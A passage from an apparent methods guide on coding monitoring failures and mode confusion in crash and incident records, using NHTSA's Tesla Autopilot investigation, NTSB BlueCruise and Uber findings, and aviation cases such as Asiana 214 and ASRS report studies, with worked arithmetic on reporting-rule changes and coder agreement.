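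Manufacturers hold the exposure data that the public file lacks. Tesla totals fleet mileage from telemetry, and one of Ford's programs logs speed, driving mode and hands-off warnings every second on approved roads. These data are also incomplete. Ford's customers must consent to share data when they first activate BlueCruise but can opt out later and keep using it, and the program that logs gaze warnings covers only a random selection of cars. If owners who dislike monitoring opt out after an update that makes the warnings stricter, the remaining data will come from drivers who tolerate monitoring better.

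Researchers outside the company get closest to this material through NHTSA's defect files, because the agency can demand video, logs and production figures. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and coded them using vehicle data that is not in any public file. The published part of each file is usually a summary. NHTSA opens an investigation because it already suspects a problem, so the crashes are not a random sample.

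California's disengagement reports are useful because they include times when a driver took over and nothing bad happened. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has collected them from companies testing autonomous cars on public roads, along with the miles each car drove. However, the reports cover trained test drivers, not customers driving Level 2 cars. Companies also have discretion over which takeovers count. Disengagements could fall after a software change because the car improved, the test driver trusted it more, or the company narrowed its definition of a disengagement. The reports also have no standard field for the software version.

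### Version numbers and monitoring under UN rules

The United Nations rules for new vehicles, which Europe, Japan and many other countries apply but the United States does not, come closer to solving the version problem. UN Regulation 156, on software updates, provides for a software identification number called the RxSWIN, where *x* is the number of another regulation. A car could have one RxSWIN for the software relevant to its steering approval and another for the software relevant to its driver assistance approval. The manufacturer must change the number when an update changes that software enough to require an extended or new approval. An inspector can read the number through a standard connection in the car, or the manufacturer can declare the software versions to the authorities instead.

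An RxSWIN identifies approved software, however, and can stay the same when an update does not affect the approval. For example, an update might make lane-keeping noticeably smoother, and so raise drivers' trust, without requiring a new number. Cars with the same number may therefore behave differently, although a different number always indicates a difference that matters to the regulator. The regulation also requires manufacturers to document their updates and the vehicles affected, and these documents would show the changes that the number misses if researchers could see them.

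UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, roughly the Level 2 category. The system must monitor the driver's engagement by checking for hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. A driver who looks away for about five seconds must get a warning. If the driver does not respond, the warnings must escalate, and the car must eventually stop itself. The manufacturer must monitor the cars it has sold for safety-critical occurrences, notify the approval authority about them, and report periodically on the system's performance.

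These duties should produce records of both warnings and serious events, which would be better for studying reliance than records of crashes alone. But the reports go to approval authorities, and the regulation does not set up a public database like NHTSA's. An update can also change how strict the attention check is, which affects the number of warnings.

### When the reporting rule changes too

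A change in the reporting rules can distort crash counts, just as a change in pilots' willingness to report distorts the ASRS count.

Suppose a manufacturer filed 100 Level 2 crash reports in the year before June 2025, 30 of them only because a vehicle needed towing. It releases an update in the same month as the amended order takes effect. Over the next year, its cars drive the same number of miles but have 20% more crashes of every kind. The 70 crashes that would still qualify become 84, and the 30 towing cases become 36 but no longer have to be reported. The manufacturer therefore files 16% fewer reports even though its cars had 20% more crashes.

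An analyst can correct this by applying the narrower rule to both years. Removing the 30 towing cases from the first year leaves 70, compared with 84 in the second, which recovers the true increase. This works only if the older reports state whether airbags deployed and whether anyone went to hospital, and some will have "unknown" in those fields. The 2025 amendment also ended most duplicate reporting by different companies, so the analyst should use NHTSA's identifier to count incidents instead of rows. Counts for the most recent months may be low because manufacturers have not yet heard about every crash.

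An earlier rule change is harder to deal with. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect on 15 May 2023, and Tesla filed its Autopilot recall, a software update, on 12 December 2023. A comparison that uses the twelve months before the recall mixes two sets of rules. Starting in mid-May avoids this but leaves only seven months of data before the recall. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) noted that the amendment partly formalized what NHTSA already required in practice, so its effect on the number of reports may have been small. That is a reason to run the comparison from both starting dates and see whether the result changes.

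NHTSA's Autopilot files present a similar problem. In its detailed analysis of crashes from 2018 to August 2022, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path in 143 of 446 cases (32%). In its supplementary analysis of the following year, the figure was 68 of 510 (13%). The earlier group included the collisions with emergency vehicles that had prompted the investigation, while the later one came from Standing General Order reports. This change in sources, rather than better software, could account for much of the fall. NHTSA did not present the fall as an improvement, and it drew similar conclusions from both groups.

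Filtering cannot correct for an update that changes what the car transmits. If a new version starts notifying the manufacturer of crashes without airbag deployment, reports will rise from the day it is installed, and only for the updated cars. Comparing them with cars still on the old version would then make the extra reports look like extra crashes. The analyst needs a crash count from a source other than the manufacturer, such as police reports or insurance claims, though these seldom establish whether the automation was on.

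## Coding monitoring failures

A monitoring failure occurs when an operator who has to supervise the automation does not notice, or notices too late, that they need to act. Some case files contain video, a speed trace and a long analysis, while others have only a paragraph from a police officer. To compare cases from before and after an update, a coder has to record the same few items from each file: how long the hazard was visible, when the operator first braked or steered, where the operator's eyes and hands were, what warnings the system gave, and how the investigator explained the event.

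NHTSA did much of this in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, so its figures make a good worked example.

### Deciding which crashes count

NHTSA set aside 489 of its 956 crashes before drawing any conclusions about drivers. According to its *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, these cases had too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three categories. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path. In 145, the car left a wet or otherwise slippery road. In 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering without meaning to, a form of mode confusion.

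Only the frontal crashes are clear candidates for coding as monitoring failures. A car that loses traction leaves its lane almost at once, so even a watchful driver has little chance of regaining control. The driver's mistake was using Autopilot in conditions for which Tesla did not recommend it. A coder should record that as over-reliance in the decision to switch the system on, and leave the monitoring entry blank. Otherwise, an update that stopped Autopilot from engaging in heavy rain would appear to have made drivers more watchful.

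The crashes that NHTSA set aside include 75 that involved FSD Beta, a more ambitious Tesla driver-assistance package. Sixty of those happened in the last year of the roughly five and a half covered. Counting them separately is reasonable, but when an owner moves from Autopilot to FSD Beta, that owner's later crashes no longer count in the Autopilot categories. If many owners switch during a study, the number of frontal Autopilot crashes can fall even if drivers supervise no better than before.

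Another 131 crashes were indeterminate, about 15% of the detailed analysis and 13% of the supplementary one. Coders should keep such cases and report their share for each software version. If a new version logs more data, coders can classify some crashes that would have been indeterminate, and the count of monitoring failures rises for that reason alone.

### Timing the hazard and the response

For each frontal crash in its detailed analysis, NHTSA tried to measure how long before impact the hazard would have come into an engaged driver's view. It had enough data to do so for 109 of the 143 crashes.

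| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109, then, the driver had at least five seconds. Whether that is enough depends on the speed. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, and the driver takes *r* seconds to react and then brakes with deceleration *a*. The car needs a distance of *vr* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. Dividing by *v* gives the shortest visible time in which the driver could stop:

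*t* = *r* + *v*/(2*a*).

At 70 miles per hour (31 metres per second), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road, *t* is 3.7 seconds. For a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react, it is 4.7 seconds. Five seconds is therefore just about enough for nearly anyone on a dry road. On a wet road, with braking at 4 m/s², even the quicker driver needs 5.4 seconds.

The 42 crashes in the 2-to-5-second band are harder to judge. At 45 miles per hour the quicker driver could stop in 2.9 seconds, so that driver could avoid a hazard visible for 3.2 seconds by braking alone at that speed, but not at 70. A coder can't tell from the band alone whether the driver could have stopped, and should record the actual number of seconds, the speed and the road surface.

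The share of frontal crashes in which the hazard was visible for five seconds or more is uncertain because 34 crashes lack usable data. The share drops from 54% to 41% if the hazard was visible for less than five seconds in all 34, and rises to 65% if it was visible for longer in all of them. NHTSA's closing summary describes all 211 frontal crashes as leaving an attentive driver adequate time to avoid or mitigate the crash. That description depends on the word "mitigate", since NHTSA allows that in the eight shortest cases an attentive driver might only have reduced the severity.

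NHTSA also used event data recorders and vehicle logs to establish what drivers did in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78%, the driver steered less than a second before the crash or not at all. At least 60% of the incidents must therefore fall into both groups.

NHTSA did not publish the two measurements together, so its summary does not show how many of the drivers who had five seconds or more also failed to brake. Coders with their own case files can avoid this problem by subtracting the time between braking and impact from the time the hazard was visible. If a hazard was visible for 8 seconds and the driver braked 0.6 seconds before impact, the driver went 7.4 seconds without braking. That figure is easier to compare across software versions than a verdict such as "inattentive".

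Each entry also needs a grade for the quality of its evidence. In July 2023 a Model Y hit a tractor-trailer turning across a highway in Warrenton, Virginia, and NHTSA inspected both the car and the scene before concluding that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. It reached a similar conclusion about a Model Y that struck a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina, but relied on public information. In the supplementary analysis, when NHTSA could not see Tesla's video and log data, it assigned confidence levels according to how much of that data Tesla held. A coder can do the same, then check whether any change after an update still appears when only the well-documented cases are included.

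### The drivers who did not crash

The 82% figure describes drivers who crashed, and late braking is one of the main causes of crashes. Drivers who braked in time are mostly absent from the file. In an invented example, an old software version needs the driver's help on 10,000 occasions, and drivers fail to intervene in time on 100 of them and crash. In 82 of those crashes, they braked late or not at all. The new version also needs help on 10,000 occasions, but 300 end in crashes, 246 of them with late or no braking. The share of missed interventions has tripled from 1% to 3%, yet the percentage of crashes with late or no braking is still 82%. The number of crashes has also tripled, but an analyst who doesn't know how often each version needed help can't attribute the increase to the drivers.

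The same percentage for Teslas driven by hand would help, since drivers without automation also hit things they failed to see. NHTSA's published comparison is with the design of other manufacturers' systems and doesn't include that figure.

Some cars do store data about successful interventions. In Ford's Mustang Mach-E, the module that runs the driver-facing camera saves a few seconds of gaze data after an airbag event, but also when the driver brakes suddenly or the car starts emergency braking, provided that BlueCruise is on. An analyst with access to many such modules could count some of the near misses as well as the crashes. (Access is a real obstacle, because it took Ford and the camera system's supplier to read the module for the NTSB.)

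Sudden braking is a poor stand-in for all successful interventions, because an attentive driver sees the queue early and brakes gently, and the module saves no record of it. Suppose drivers have to step in on 1,000 occasions, and they brake gently on 900, brake suddenly on 90 and crash on 10. The missed share calculated from the module's data is 10 in 100, or 10%, when the true share is 1%. If drivers watch the road less after an update and react later, they might brake gently on 600 occasions, brake suddenly on 390 and still crash on 10. The calculated share then falls to 10 in 400, or 2.5%, a fourfold improvement, even though drivers are supervising the automation less well.

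### Eyes, hands and warnings

Braking times show that a driver responded late, and gaze data can sometimes show why. The car's own attention check is less useful. According to NHTSA, the drivers in the Autopilot crashes it reviewed had met Tesla's criteria for engagement, so a coder can't assume that a driver who got no warning was paying attention.

For the Mach-E crash in San Antonio, the NTSB had gaze data for the last five seconds. The driver looked at the central display for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. He looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. He told police that he had been following directions to a charging station. The coder can enter "eyes off the road for at least 4.6 of the last 5 seconds, probably reading navigation", and records rarely support a more precise entry.

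The camera system still rated the driver attentive because a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart its timer. Coders should work from the glances themselves rather than the system's rating, especially in a study of updates. If a new version required a one-second glance to restart the timer, the same eye movements might count as distraction, and drivers would seem to have become less attentive.

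The module also saved a single photograph, taken two seconds before impact. It shows the driver facing forward, his head on or near the headrest, his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. The coder should give more weight to the gaze data, which show his eyes moving between the display and the road, because a single frame can catch a blink. The coder should still note the conflict with the photograph, which on its own might well lead someone to code him as falling asleep.

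Warnings need two entries, one for what the system did and another for how the operator responded. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car twice dropped out of hands-free mode and alerted the driver to hold the wheel, and both times it detected his hands within two seconds. This is modest evidence that he tended to respond to prompts before the crash, and it suggests that an earlier or stricter warning to keep his eyes on the road might have worked.

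Gaze data can also be wrong in ways a coder cannot detect from the data alone. In Philadelphia in March 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit stopped cars at about 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour work zone, killing two people. The NTSB concluded that the driver was probably using her phone, and that Ford's system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at something held up in front of it. An entry of "eyes forward" would therefore have been weak evidence that she was watching the road.

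Video of the operator was central to an older case, from March 2018, in which a test car running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car's only operator was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but the video showed her looking down, and the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact, began to steer less than a second before it, and braked only afterwards. The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The time for which a person could have seen her may differ, but the NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, so the crash is a clear monitoring failure on these entries.

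### What investigators conclude

An investigator's explanation is valuable because the investigator has usually seen more than the coder. It is also an interpretation, so it belongs in a separate entry that the coder fills in last, preferably in the investigator's own words.

The NTSB's 2019 report on Tempe described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. In its statement of probable cause, however, the operator's failure is distraction by her phone, and complacency comes up only in a criticism of Uber, which lacked adequate ways of dealing with it among its operators. The camera recorded where she was looking. The step from there to complacency rests on what researchers know about operators in general, and people also look at their phones in cars with no automation at all. (Whether the term means anything beyond the lapse itself is the subject of the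 dispute between Dekker and Parasuraman.)

In its 2026 BlueCruise report, the NTSB again blamed distraction, but this time it attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. For San Antonio, it described that overreliance as "excess dependence and failure to properly monitor the system". A coder can accept this as overreliance, since a Level 2 driver who looks at the road for 0.4 seconds in five is relying on the car far more than he should. But the description is much weaker evidence that overreliance caused the distraction, because it includes the failure to monitor in what it counts as overreliance. A driver looking for a charging station at night might have stared at the map in any car, although probably not for so long.

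The evidence from the Philadelphia crash is less clear. The NTSB lists alcohol, its effects possibly worsened by cannabis, along with probable phone use, overreliance and speeding, and says these factors may have interacted. A coder can record a monitoring failure with some confidence and overreliance with less, but would be wrong to record over-trust on this evidence.

Both files contain good evidence about what the car could do. Ford designed the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles per hour, because of the risk of braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual does not mention this limit, so a driver who had often felt the car brake smoothly behind slower traffic could easily have expected it to brake for a stopped car too. Shepardson, reporting on the NTSB's findings, quotes its chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that both crashes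 would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise. If she is right, a driver who relied on the car more for this kind of hazard after the update would have had no good reason to.

NHTSA went further than the NTSB and made a claim about trust, writing of a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA supported the claim with crash data, vehicle tests, expert assessments and the product's name, but mentions no survey of drivers in its account of the investigation. The claim is plausible, and a regulator may not need more evidence, but a coder should record it as NHTSA's inference.

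### Pilots' reports

Airliners don't normally record where pilots look, so coders in aviation depend much more on what pilots write. In AeroSafety World (2010), Hemant Bhana describes a study of ASRS reports by American airline crews from January 1999 to January 2009. He searched the narratives and synopses for variations of "automation", "complacency" and the abbreviations for the flight management computer, and found over 560 records. He sorted the behaviour they described into four kinds of complacency: failing to notice a mode after a distraction, failing to cross-check what the crew had programmed, failing to monitor what the automation then did, and over-relying on the automation when manual flying was called for.

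The descriptions of behaviour are more useful to a coder than the labels. One of Bhana's examples of "distraction complacency" is a crew that misses a mode change when a system failure suddenly increases its workload. Those pilots may have had no choice about where they looked. Searching for the word "complacency" is also risky in a study of updates, because a training course that popularised the word would produce more matching reports even if crews behaved as before.

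Bhana then surveyed 273 pilots at one airline about how often they made particular checks. About 76% said they almost always monitored the aircraft's mode during manoeuvres such as starting a descent, but only 20% almost always checked it after an interruption. The airline's manual required the first check in bold type and gave very little guidance about the second. Coders should therefore record what the procedures required at the time. If an airline rewrites its manual when it installs new software, crews may check more often without trusting the automation any less.

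Cockpit voice recordings can partly make up for the missing gaze data. In *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010), several pilots from the same survey describe saying each mode change aloud so that the other pilot looks as well. A callout at the right moment is decent evidence that the pilots were monitoring, but silence is weaker evidence that they weren't, unless the airline requires the callout.

Pilots' memories can be unreliable even when the pilots are honest. Wood (2004), in *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation*, a preliminary study for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, describes research in which 19 of 20 experienced crews shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. No other instrument indicated a fire, but the pilots believed they had seen information confirming it. In an incident report, such a crew would sincerely say that a cross-check had confirmed the fire.

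Wood also searched British mandatory reports from 2002 and 2003, using four classes: failures of the automation, programming errors, organisational errors and design errors. Delays in getting the data left him with few analytical findings. His classes describe where a problem began, but a crew can fail to notice a problem in any class, so monitoring failures need to be coded separately.

In *Aircraft automation and human performance*, Hörhager (2025) analysed 496 first-hand pilot reports to ASRS from 2017 to 2024. The problems included altitude violations, unstable approaches and programming errors, as well as dependence on automatic flight and loss of skill. The yearly averages, 62 reports here and roughly 56 in Bhana's study, can't show a trend because reporting is voluntary and the two researchers selected reports differently.

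### Whether two coders agree

Hörhager checked the coding with Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. Kappa could be used, for example, when two people read the same 100 reports and decide whether each contains a monitoring failure.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 30 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 50 |

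They agree on 80 reports, so observed agreement is 0.80. But each of them answers "yes" 40% of the time, and two people who did that at random would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 of the reports. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

*κ* = (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

This is tolerable for a first attempt, but the coders should discuss the 20 disputed reports, tighten their definitions and test themselves again on new reports.

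Raw agreement overstates coders' reliability when a code is rare. If two coders both find a monitoring failure in 2 of 100 reports, both find none in 88, and disagree on the other 10, five each way, they agree on 90% of the reports, but kappa is only 0.23. Nearly all of their agreement is on reports without a monitoring failure, and they agree on only 2 of the 12 reports that at least one of them flagged.

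Agreement isn't accuracy, since two coders with the same training can make the same mistake. What a mistake does to the result depends on whether it is equally common before and after the update. Let *p* be the true share of reports with a monitoring failure, *s* the fraction of those that a coder catches, and *f* the fraction of the others that the coder wrongly marks "yes". The coded share is then

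*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, a true rise from 40% to 50% appears as a rise from 38% to 45%. Constant error rates make a real change look smaller but don't create a false one. But if the true share stays at 40% and *f* rises from 0.1 to 0.2 for the new version, the coded share rises from 38% to 44% solely because of the change in *f*.

The same arithmetic applies when a language model codes the narratives, a tempting option when there are thousands to read. People should code a random sample from each software version by hand, without seeing the model's answers, and use it to estimate *s* and *f* separately for each version. They can then calculate the true share as *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). A single accuracy figure for the whole collection is not enough, because it could hide the difference in accuracy between versions that produces a false result.

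### Hindsight and knowledge of the version

Everyone who codes a crash file already knows the outcome. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that telling people the outcome of an event made that outcome seem more likely in retrospect. A coder who knows that there was a truck across the road will tend to think the truck was obvious and that the driver should have noticed it.

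Even measuring how long a hazard was visible takes some judgement, because the coder has to choose the video frame in which an engaged driver would have seen it. A person who knows where to look will choose an early frame. It would be better to show the video, mixed with uneventful clips, to several people who don't know what happens and have them press a button when they see something that requires action. For written reports, an assistant can cut the narrative just before the outcome and ask the coder what a well-calibrated operator would have done next.

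Hindsight affects the coding of both versions, so its effect may partly cancel out when they are compared. Knowing the software version is a bigger problem. A coder who has read that an update made drivers complacent may code doubtful cases as complacency for the new version only, which would make *f* differ between the two groups. To prevent this, one person can remove dates, version numbers and release notes from the files and shuffle them before another person codes them.

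Hiding the software version from the coder is difficult because a new warning chime or message can reveal it. The coder can therefore complete the entries for braking and gaze before seeing the one for warnings. At the end, the coder should also guess the version of each file. With 100 files split evenly between two versions, random guessing would give about 50 correct answers, and 60 or more would suggest that the blinding had failed. If the coder is a language model, its training data may have included news stories about famous crashes, so its coding of those crashes could reflect the version even after it is deleted from the file.

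## Coding mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when an operator acts on a mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in. It can happen even when the operator is watching closely. For example, a driver watching the road may see the car begin to drift and wait for it to steer back because she believes lane-keeping is on when it has switched off.

Mode confusion and over-trust look much the same in a crash file, because the operator leaves a job to automation that is not doing it. A coder can separate them by asking whether the operator would have acted differently if someone had named the active mode aloud. The driver above would have grabbed the wheel. A driver who over-trusts lane-keeping on a sharp bend would not have acted differently, because they already know it is on.

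### Evidence of a wrong belief

The coder needs to know which mode the operator selected, which mode was active, what the display showed, and what sounds played and for how long. Recorders and logs are better sources for these than memory. Coding confusion requires an action that makes sense only if the operator believed a different mode was active. A mismatch between the selected and active modes is not enough, because an operator may notice it and fix it within a second or two.

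A single number in a record is sometimes enough to identify mode confusion. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists accidents and incidents involving automation, including several in which Airbus A320 crews mixed up two ways of setting a descent, as an angle or as a vertical speed. Before the fatal crash at Strasbourg in 1992, the crew had apparently selected 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree path means descending at about 820 feet per minute. The crew would hardly have wanted four times that rate on an ordinary approach, so the entry makes sense only as an angle.

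Inaction is weaker evidence. An operator who does nothing may believe that the automation has the matter in hand, or may not be looking.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The weather was clear. The pilot flying was an experienced captain, but he was still training on the 777 and had only 33.5 hours of airline flying on it. An instructor was the pilot monitoring, and a third pilot observed from behind them.

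The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, was central to the accident. In speed mode (SPD), it adjusts thrust to keep the speed the pilots selected. In thrust mode (THR), it sets the thrust for a climb or descent. In HOLD, it leaves the levers where they are. The pilots also used an autopilot mode called flight level change (FLCH), which takes the aircraft to a selected altitude and controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. The times below come mostly from passages of the official report that Albright reprints on his website for pilots.

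| Time | What the pilots did | Autothrottle mode |
|---|---|---|
| 11:23:57 | Chose a fixed rate of descent | SPD |
| About 11:26 | Set 3,000 feet, the altitude for an abandoned approach | SPD |
| 11:26:26 | Selected FLCH at about 1,500 feet | THR |
| 11:26:29 | Disconnected the autopilot and began pulling the levers back | THR |
| 11:26:33 | Levers reached idle | HOLD |
| 11:26:38 | Selected a speed of 137 knots | HOLD |
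| 11:27:15 | Passed 500 feet at 137 knots, engines still idling | HOLD |
| 11:27:43 | Monitoring pilot said "speed" and pushed the levers forward | HOLD, then THR |

The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected FLCH to descend faster. But less than a minute earlier he had set the altitude window to 3,000 feet, so the automation began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD.

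HOLD had also been active five minutes earlier, at 211 knots, but it did no harm then because the autopilot was controlling speed by raising or lowering the nose. With the autopilot off, the same word on the display meant that no automatic system was controlling speed.

The 777 also has a safety feature that pilots call autothrottle wake-up. Cox, who investigated the accident for the NTSB, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that it engages the autothrottle if speed stays below a threshold for one second. On this approach the threshold was 124 knots. Cox describes HOLD as an exception in which wake-up does not work. An article published by Informa Markets points out the paradox that wake-up would have engaged the autothrottle if the pilot had disconnected it completely, but not while it was still connected in HOLD.

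The crew nearly restored speed control by accident. The flight directors are displays that show each pilot how to steer. When the autopilot is off, having both flight directors off at the same time resets the autothrottle to speed mode. According to the NTSB's board presentation *Operational Factors*, Asiana pilots had an informal practice of switching both off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. On this flight, the two were never off at the same time, so the reset did not happen.

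All three pilots told investigators they had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and keep the selected speed. None of them recalled seeing the mode changes on the display. The pilot flying remembered thinking about FLCH but could not recall whether he had selected it, so investigators could determine which mode he had chosen only from the flight data.

Selecting 137 knots five seconds after HOLD appeared fits a mistaken belief that the autothrottle was still controlling speed, since the selected speed no longer affected thrust. But it isn't conclusive, because pilots also use the selected speed as a reference mark. A later action is stronger evidence. When the monitoring pilot said "it's low", the pilot flying pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. Lacagnina (2014) writes in *Mismanaged Descent* that the pilot flying apparently took the remark to be about height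 and still thought the autothrottle would control speed. Together with the interviews, this is good evidence of mode confusion.

The pilot flying was probably wrong about more than the mode. He told investigators that the autothrottle was "always working" and would maintain speed even after he had moved the levers by hand in FLCH. If someone had said "HOLD" aloud, he might have done nothing different. This is over-trust in one protective feature, and there is some evidence for it besides the crash. Other Asiana pilots had similar misunderstandings, and simulator training demonstrated wake-up without showing the exception. However, Cox reports that an instructor who had met the exception himself had taught this pilot about it. A student would probably remember the demonstration better than the lecture, though, and the pilot's own account remains the best evidence of what he believed.

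### How the NTSB divided the cause

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) treats understanding, monitoring and design as separate problems. It says the pilot unintentionally deactivated speed control because of a "faulty mental model" of the automation. Its statement of probable cause separately lists inadequate airspeed monitoring, along with the badly managed descent and the late decision to abandon the landing. It lists the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and the poor description of that complexity in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, only as contributing factors.

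William Bramble, another investigator, said the board wrote its probable cause statement to list four human failings in chronological order. Rosenkrans (2015) reports in *Lasting Impact* that Bramble added a fifth, which the statement only implies: nobody detected the pilot's error. The pilot flying had not called out the mode he selected, and the monitoring pilot was busy with the flaps.

There is also strong evidence that the pilots failed to monitor their airspeed. Cox counts 28 seconds from when the speed first fell below 137 knots to when the levers moved forward, on a sunny day with the runway in full view and several indications that the aircraft was low and slow. He finds it hard to understand why none of the three pilots acted sooner. Bramble's explanation is that people look where they expect to find trouble, and these pilots expected none from the airspeed. He also cites their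 workload and fatigue.

If Bramble is right, the confusion partly caused the monitoring failure. A coder should still record both, because a crew that had glanced at the airspeed could have saved the aircraft without understanding HOLD. But an analyst who adds up codes instead of events would count this accident twice. Aydoğdu (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Avionic Systems Automation*, says that excessive reliance, misread modes and the resulting loss of situational awareness contributed jointly to the accident. That is defensible as a summary but too coarse for comparing software versions.

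Asiana put more emphasis on the autothrottle's design. According to KQED, the airline accepted that the crew had failed to monitor airspeed but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained speed even after the pilot put it in HOLD, a problem American and European regulators had warned Boeing about. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) letter to the FAA, the NTSB asked for better training on autothrottle modes and a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed. If the autothrottle had worked as Asiana wanted, the pilots' belief about it would have been correct. An update can therefore reduce confusion without operators learning anything new, so a coder has to judge each belief against the software version running at the time.

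### Drivers who switched off the steering

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with a cruise control that maintains its speed and following distance. In the 111 crashes that NHTSA called inadvertent override, the driver's steering cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept driving at speed with nobody steering it. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail.

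Some drivers pushed the wheel past the override threshold, and the car drifted out of its lane. Others made intermittent inputs that changed the car's heading and generally sent it off the road. In 43 of the 55 crashes, the impact came less than five seconds after the override.

A car can drift to the edge of its lane in well under five seconds, so much of that time comes too late to help. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side. At 70 miles per hour, pointing one degree away from the lane's direction, it moves sideways at about 0.55 metres per second and reaches the line in 1.6 seconds. At two degrees, it takes 0.8 seconds.

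The short interval fits mode confusion, because a driver who thinks the car is steering won't steer in those first moments. But the driver might also have bumped the wheel while reaching for something, or taken over deliberately and steered badly. NHTSA wrote only that drivers "may have" cancelled the steering inadvertently or unknowingly, and a coder should be equally cautious unless a file shows what the driver expected. Useful evidence would include a hand leaving the wheel just after the override, or a driver's statement that the car had failed to take a bend.

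NHTSA named driver disengagement, together with the design of Autopilot, as the key contributor to these crashes. The driver had to turn the wheel to cause the override, but that doesn't show that the driver was watching the road. A driver who is watching can see the car leaving its lane and correct it without knowing which functions are on. One crash may therefore need both a mode confusion code, to explain why the driver stopped steering, and a monitoring failure code, to explain why the driver didn't notice the drift. The monitoring code needs its own evidence, such as gaze data, because in the fastest of these crashes even an attentive driver who expected the car to steer might have reacted too late.

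Autopilot's design made both errors more dangerous. It resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off when the driver overcame the resistance, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The competing systems NHTSA tested suspended lane-centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically, so the same careless nudge would usually have had no consequences. Tesla's later single-pull activation also changed how drivers enter these modes.

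These crashes were mostly mild. NHTSA lists no fatal crashes among the 111, and one injury among the 55 it examined in detail. The 143 frontal crashes in the same analysis involved ten deaths and 49 injuries. A researcher who starts from fatal accidents would therefore find much inattention but almost none of this confusion. A similar case in aviation was fatal, however. In the 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami, a light force on the control wheel disengaged the altitude-hold function while the crew worked on the landing gear. This accident warrants a code for probable mode confusion in addition to the one for monitoring failure.

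### What surprised airline pilots

Incidents that end safely provide many more examples. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched ASRS for reports from 2012 in which American airline crews mentioned automation. They found 558, and in 234 of these the automatic flight system had done something the pilots did not expect. They sorted the reports by what had surprised the crew.

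| What surprised the crew | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's speed or path had already changed substantially | 149 | 64% |
| The automation's operation, such as a disconnection or mode change | 35 | 15% |
| The displays or the stored flight plan | 28 | 12% |
| A control movement, before the path changed much | 21 | 9% |
| Other | 1 | Under 1% |

The surprise itself was an unexpected mode change in only ten reports, about 4%. This doesn't show that mode confusion is rare, because crews more often discovered a problem from what the aircraft did, and air traffic control noticed 63% of course deviations before the pilots did. Gawron describes a similar result in a 1996 FAA review, where lack of mode awareness was a factor in 6% of reports. The reviewers suggested that the figure was low because it is difficult to report something you are not aware of.

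Surprise is also a much broader category than mode confusion. Trippe and Mauro recorded each event as a sequence: the trigger, the contributing factors, the problem, its detection and the crew's response. In a typical case, a controller changes the route, a pilot enters the change incorrectly, and the aircraft later turns the wrong way. The mistake is in the data the pilot entered, and the pilot may have known exactly which mode was active.

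Of the surprises, 213 had an identifiable source. Pilots' actions set off 140 of these (66%), the automatic flight system 16%, other aircraft systems 8% and the environment 7%, which leaves 3%. Of the 140, 73 happened while pilots were trying to follow instructions from air traffic control, and about 28 while they were dealing with equipment problems. Of all the surprises, 55% came during arrival and approach, when controllers make the most demands. A busier airspace or a new arrival procedure could therefore increase surprises in the same month as a software update.

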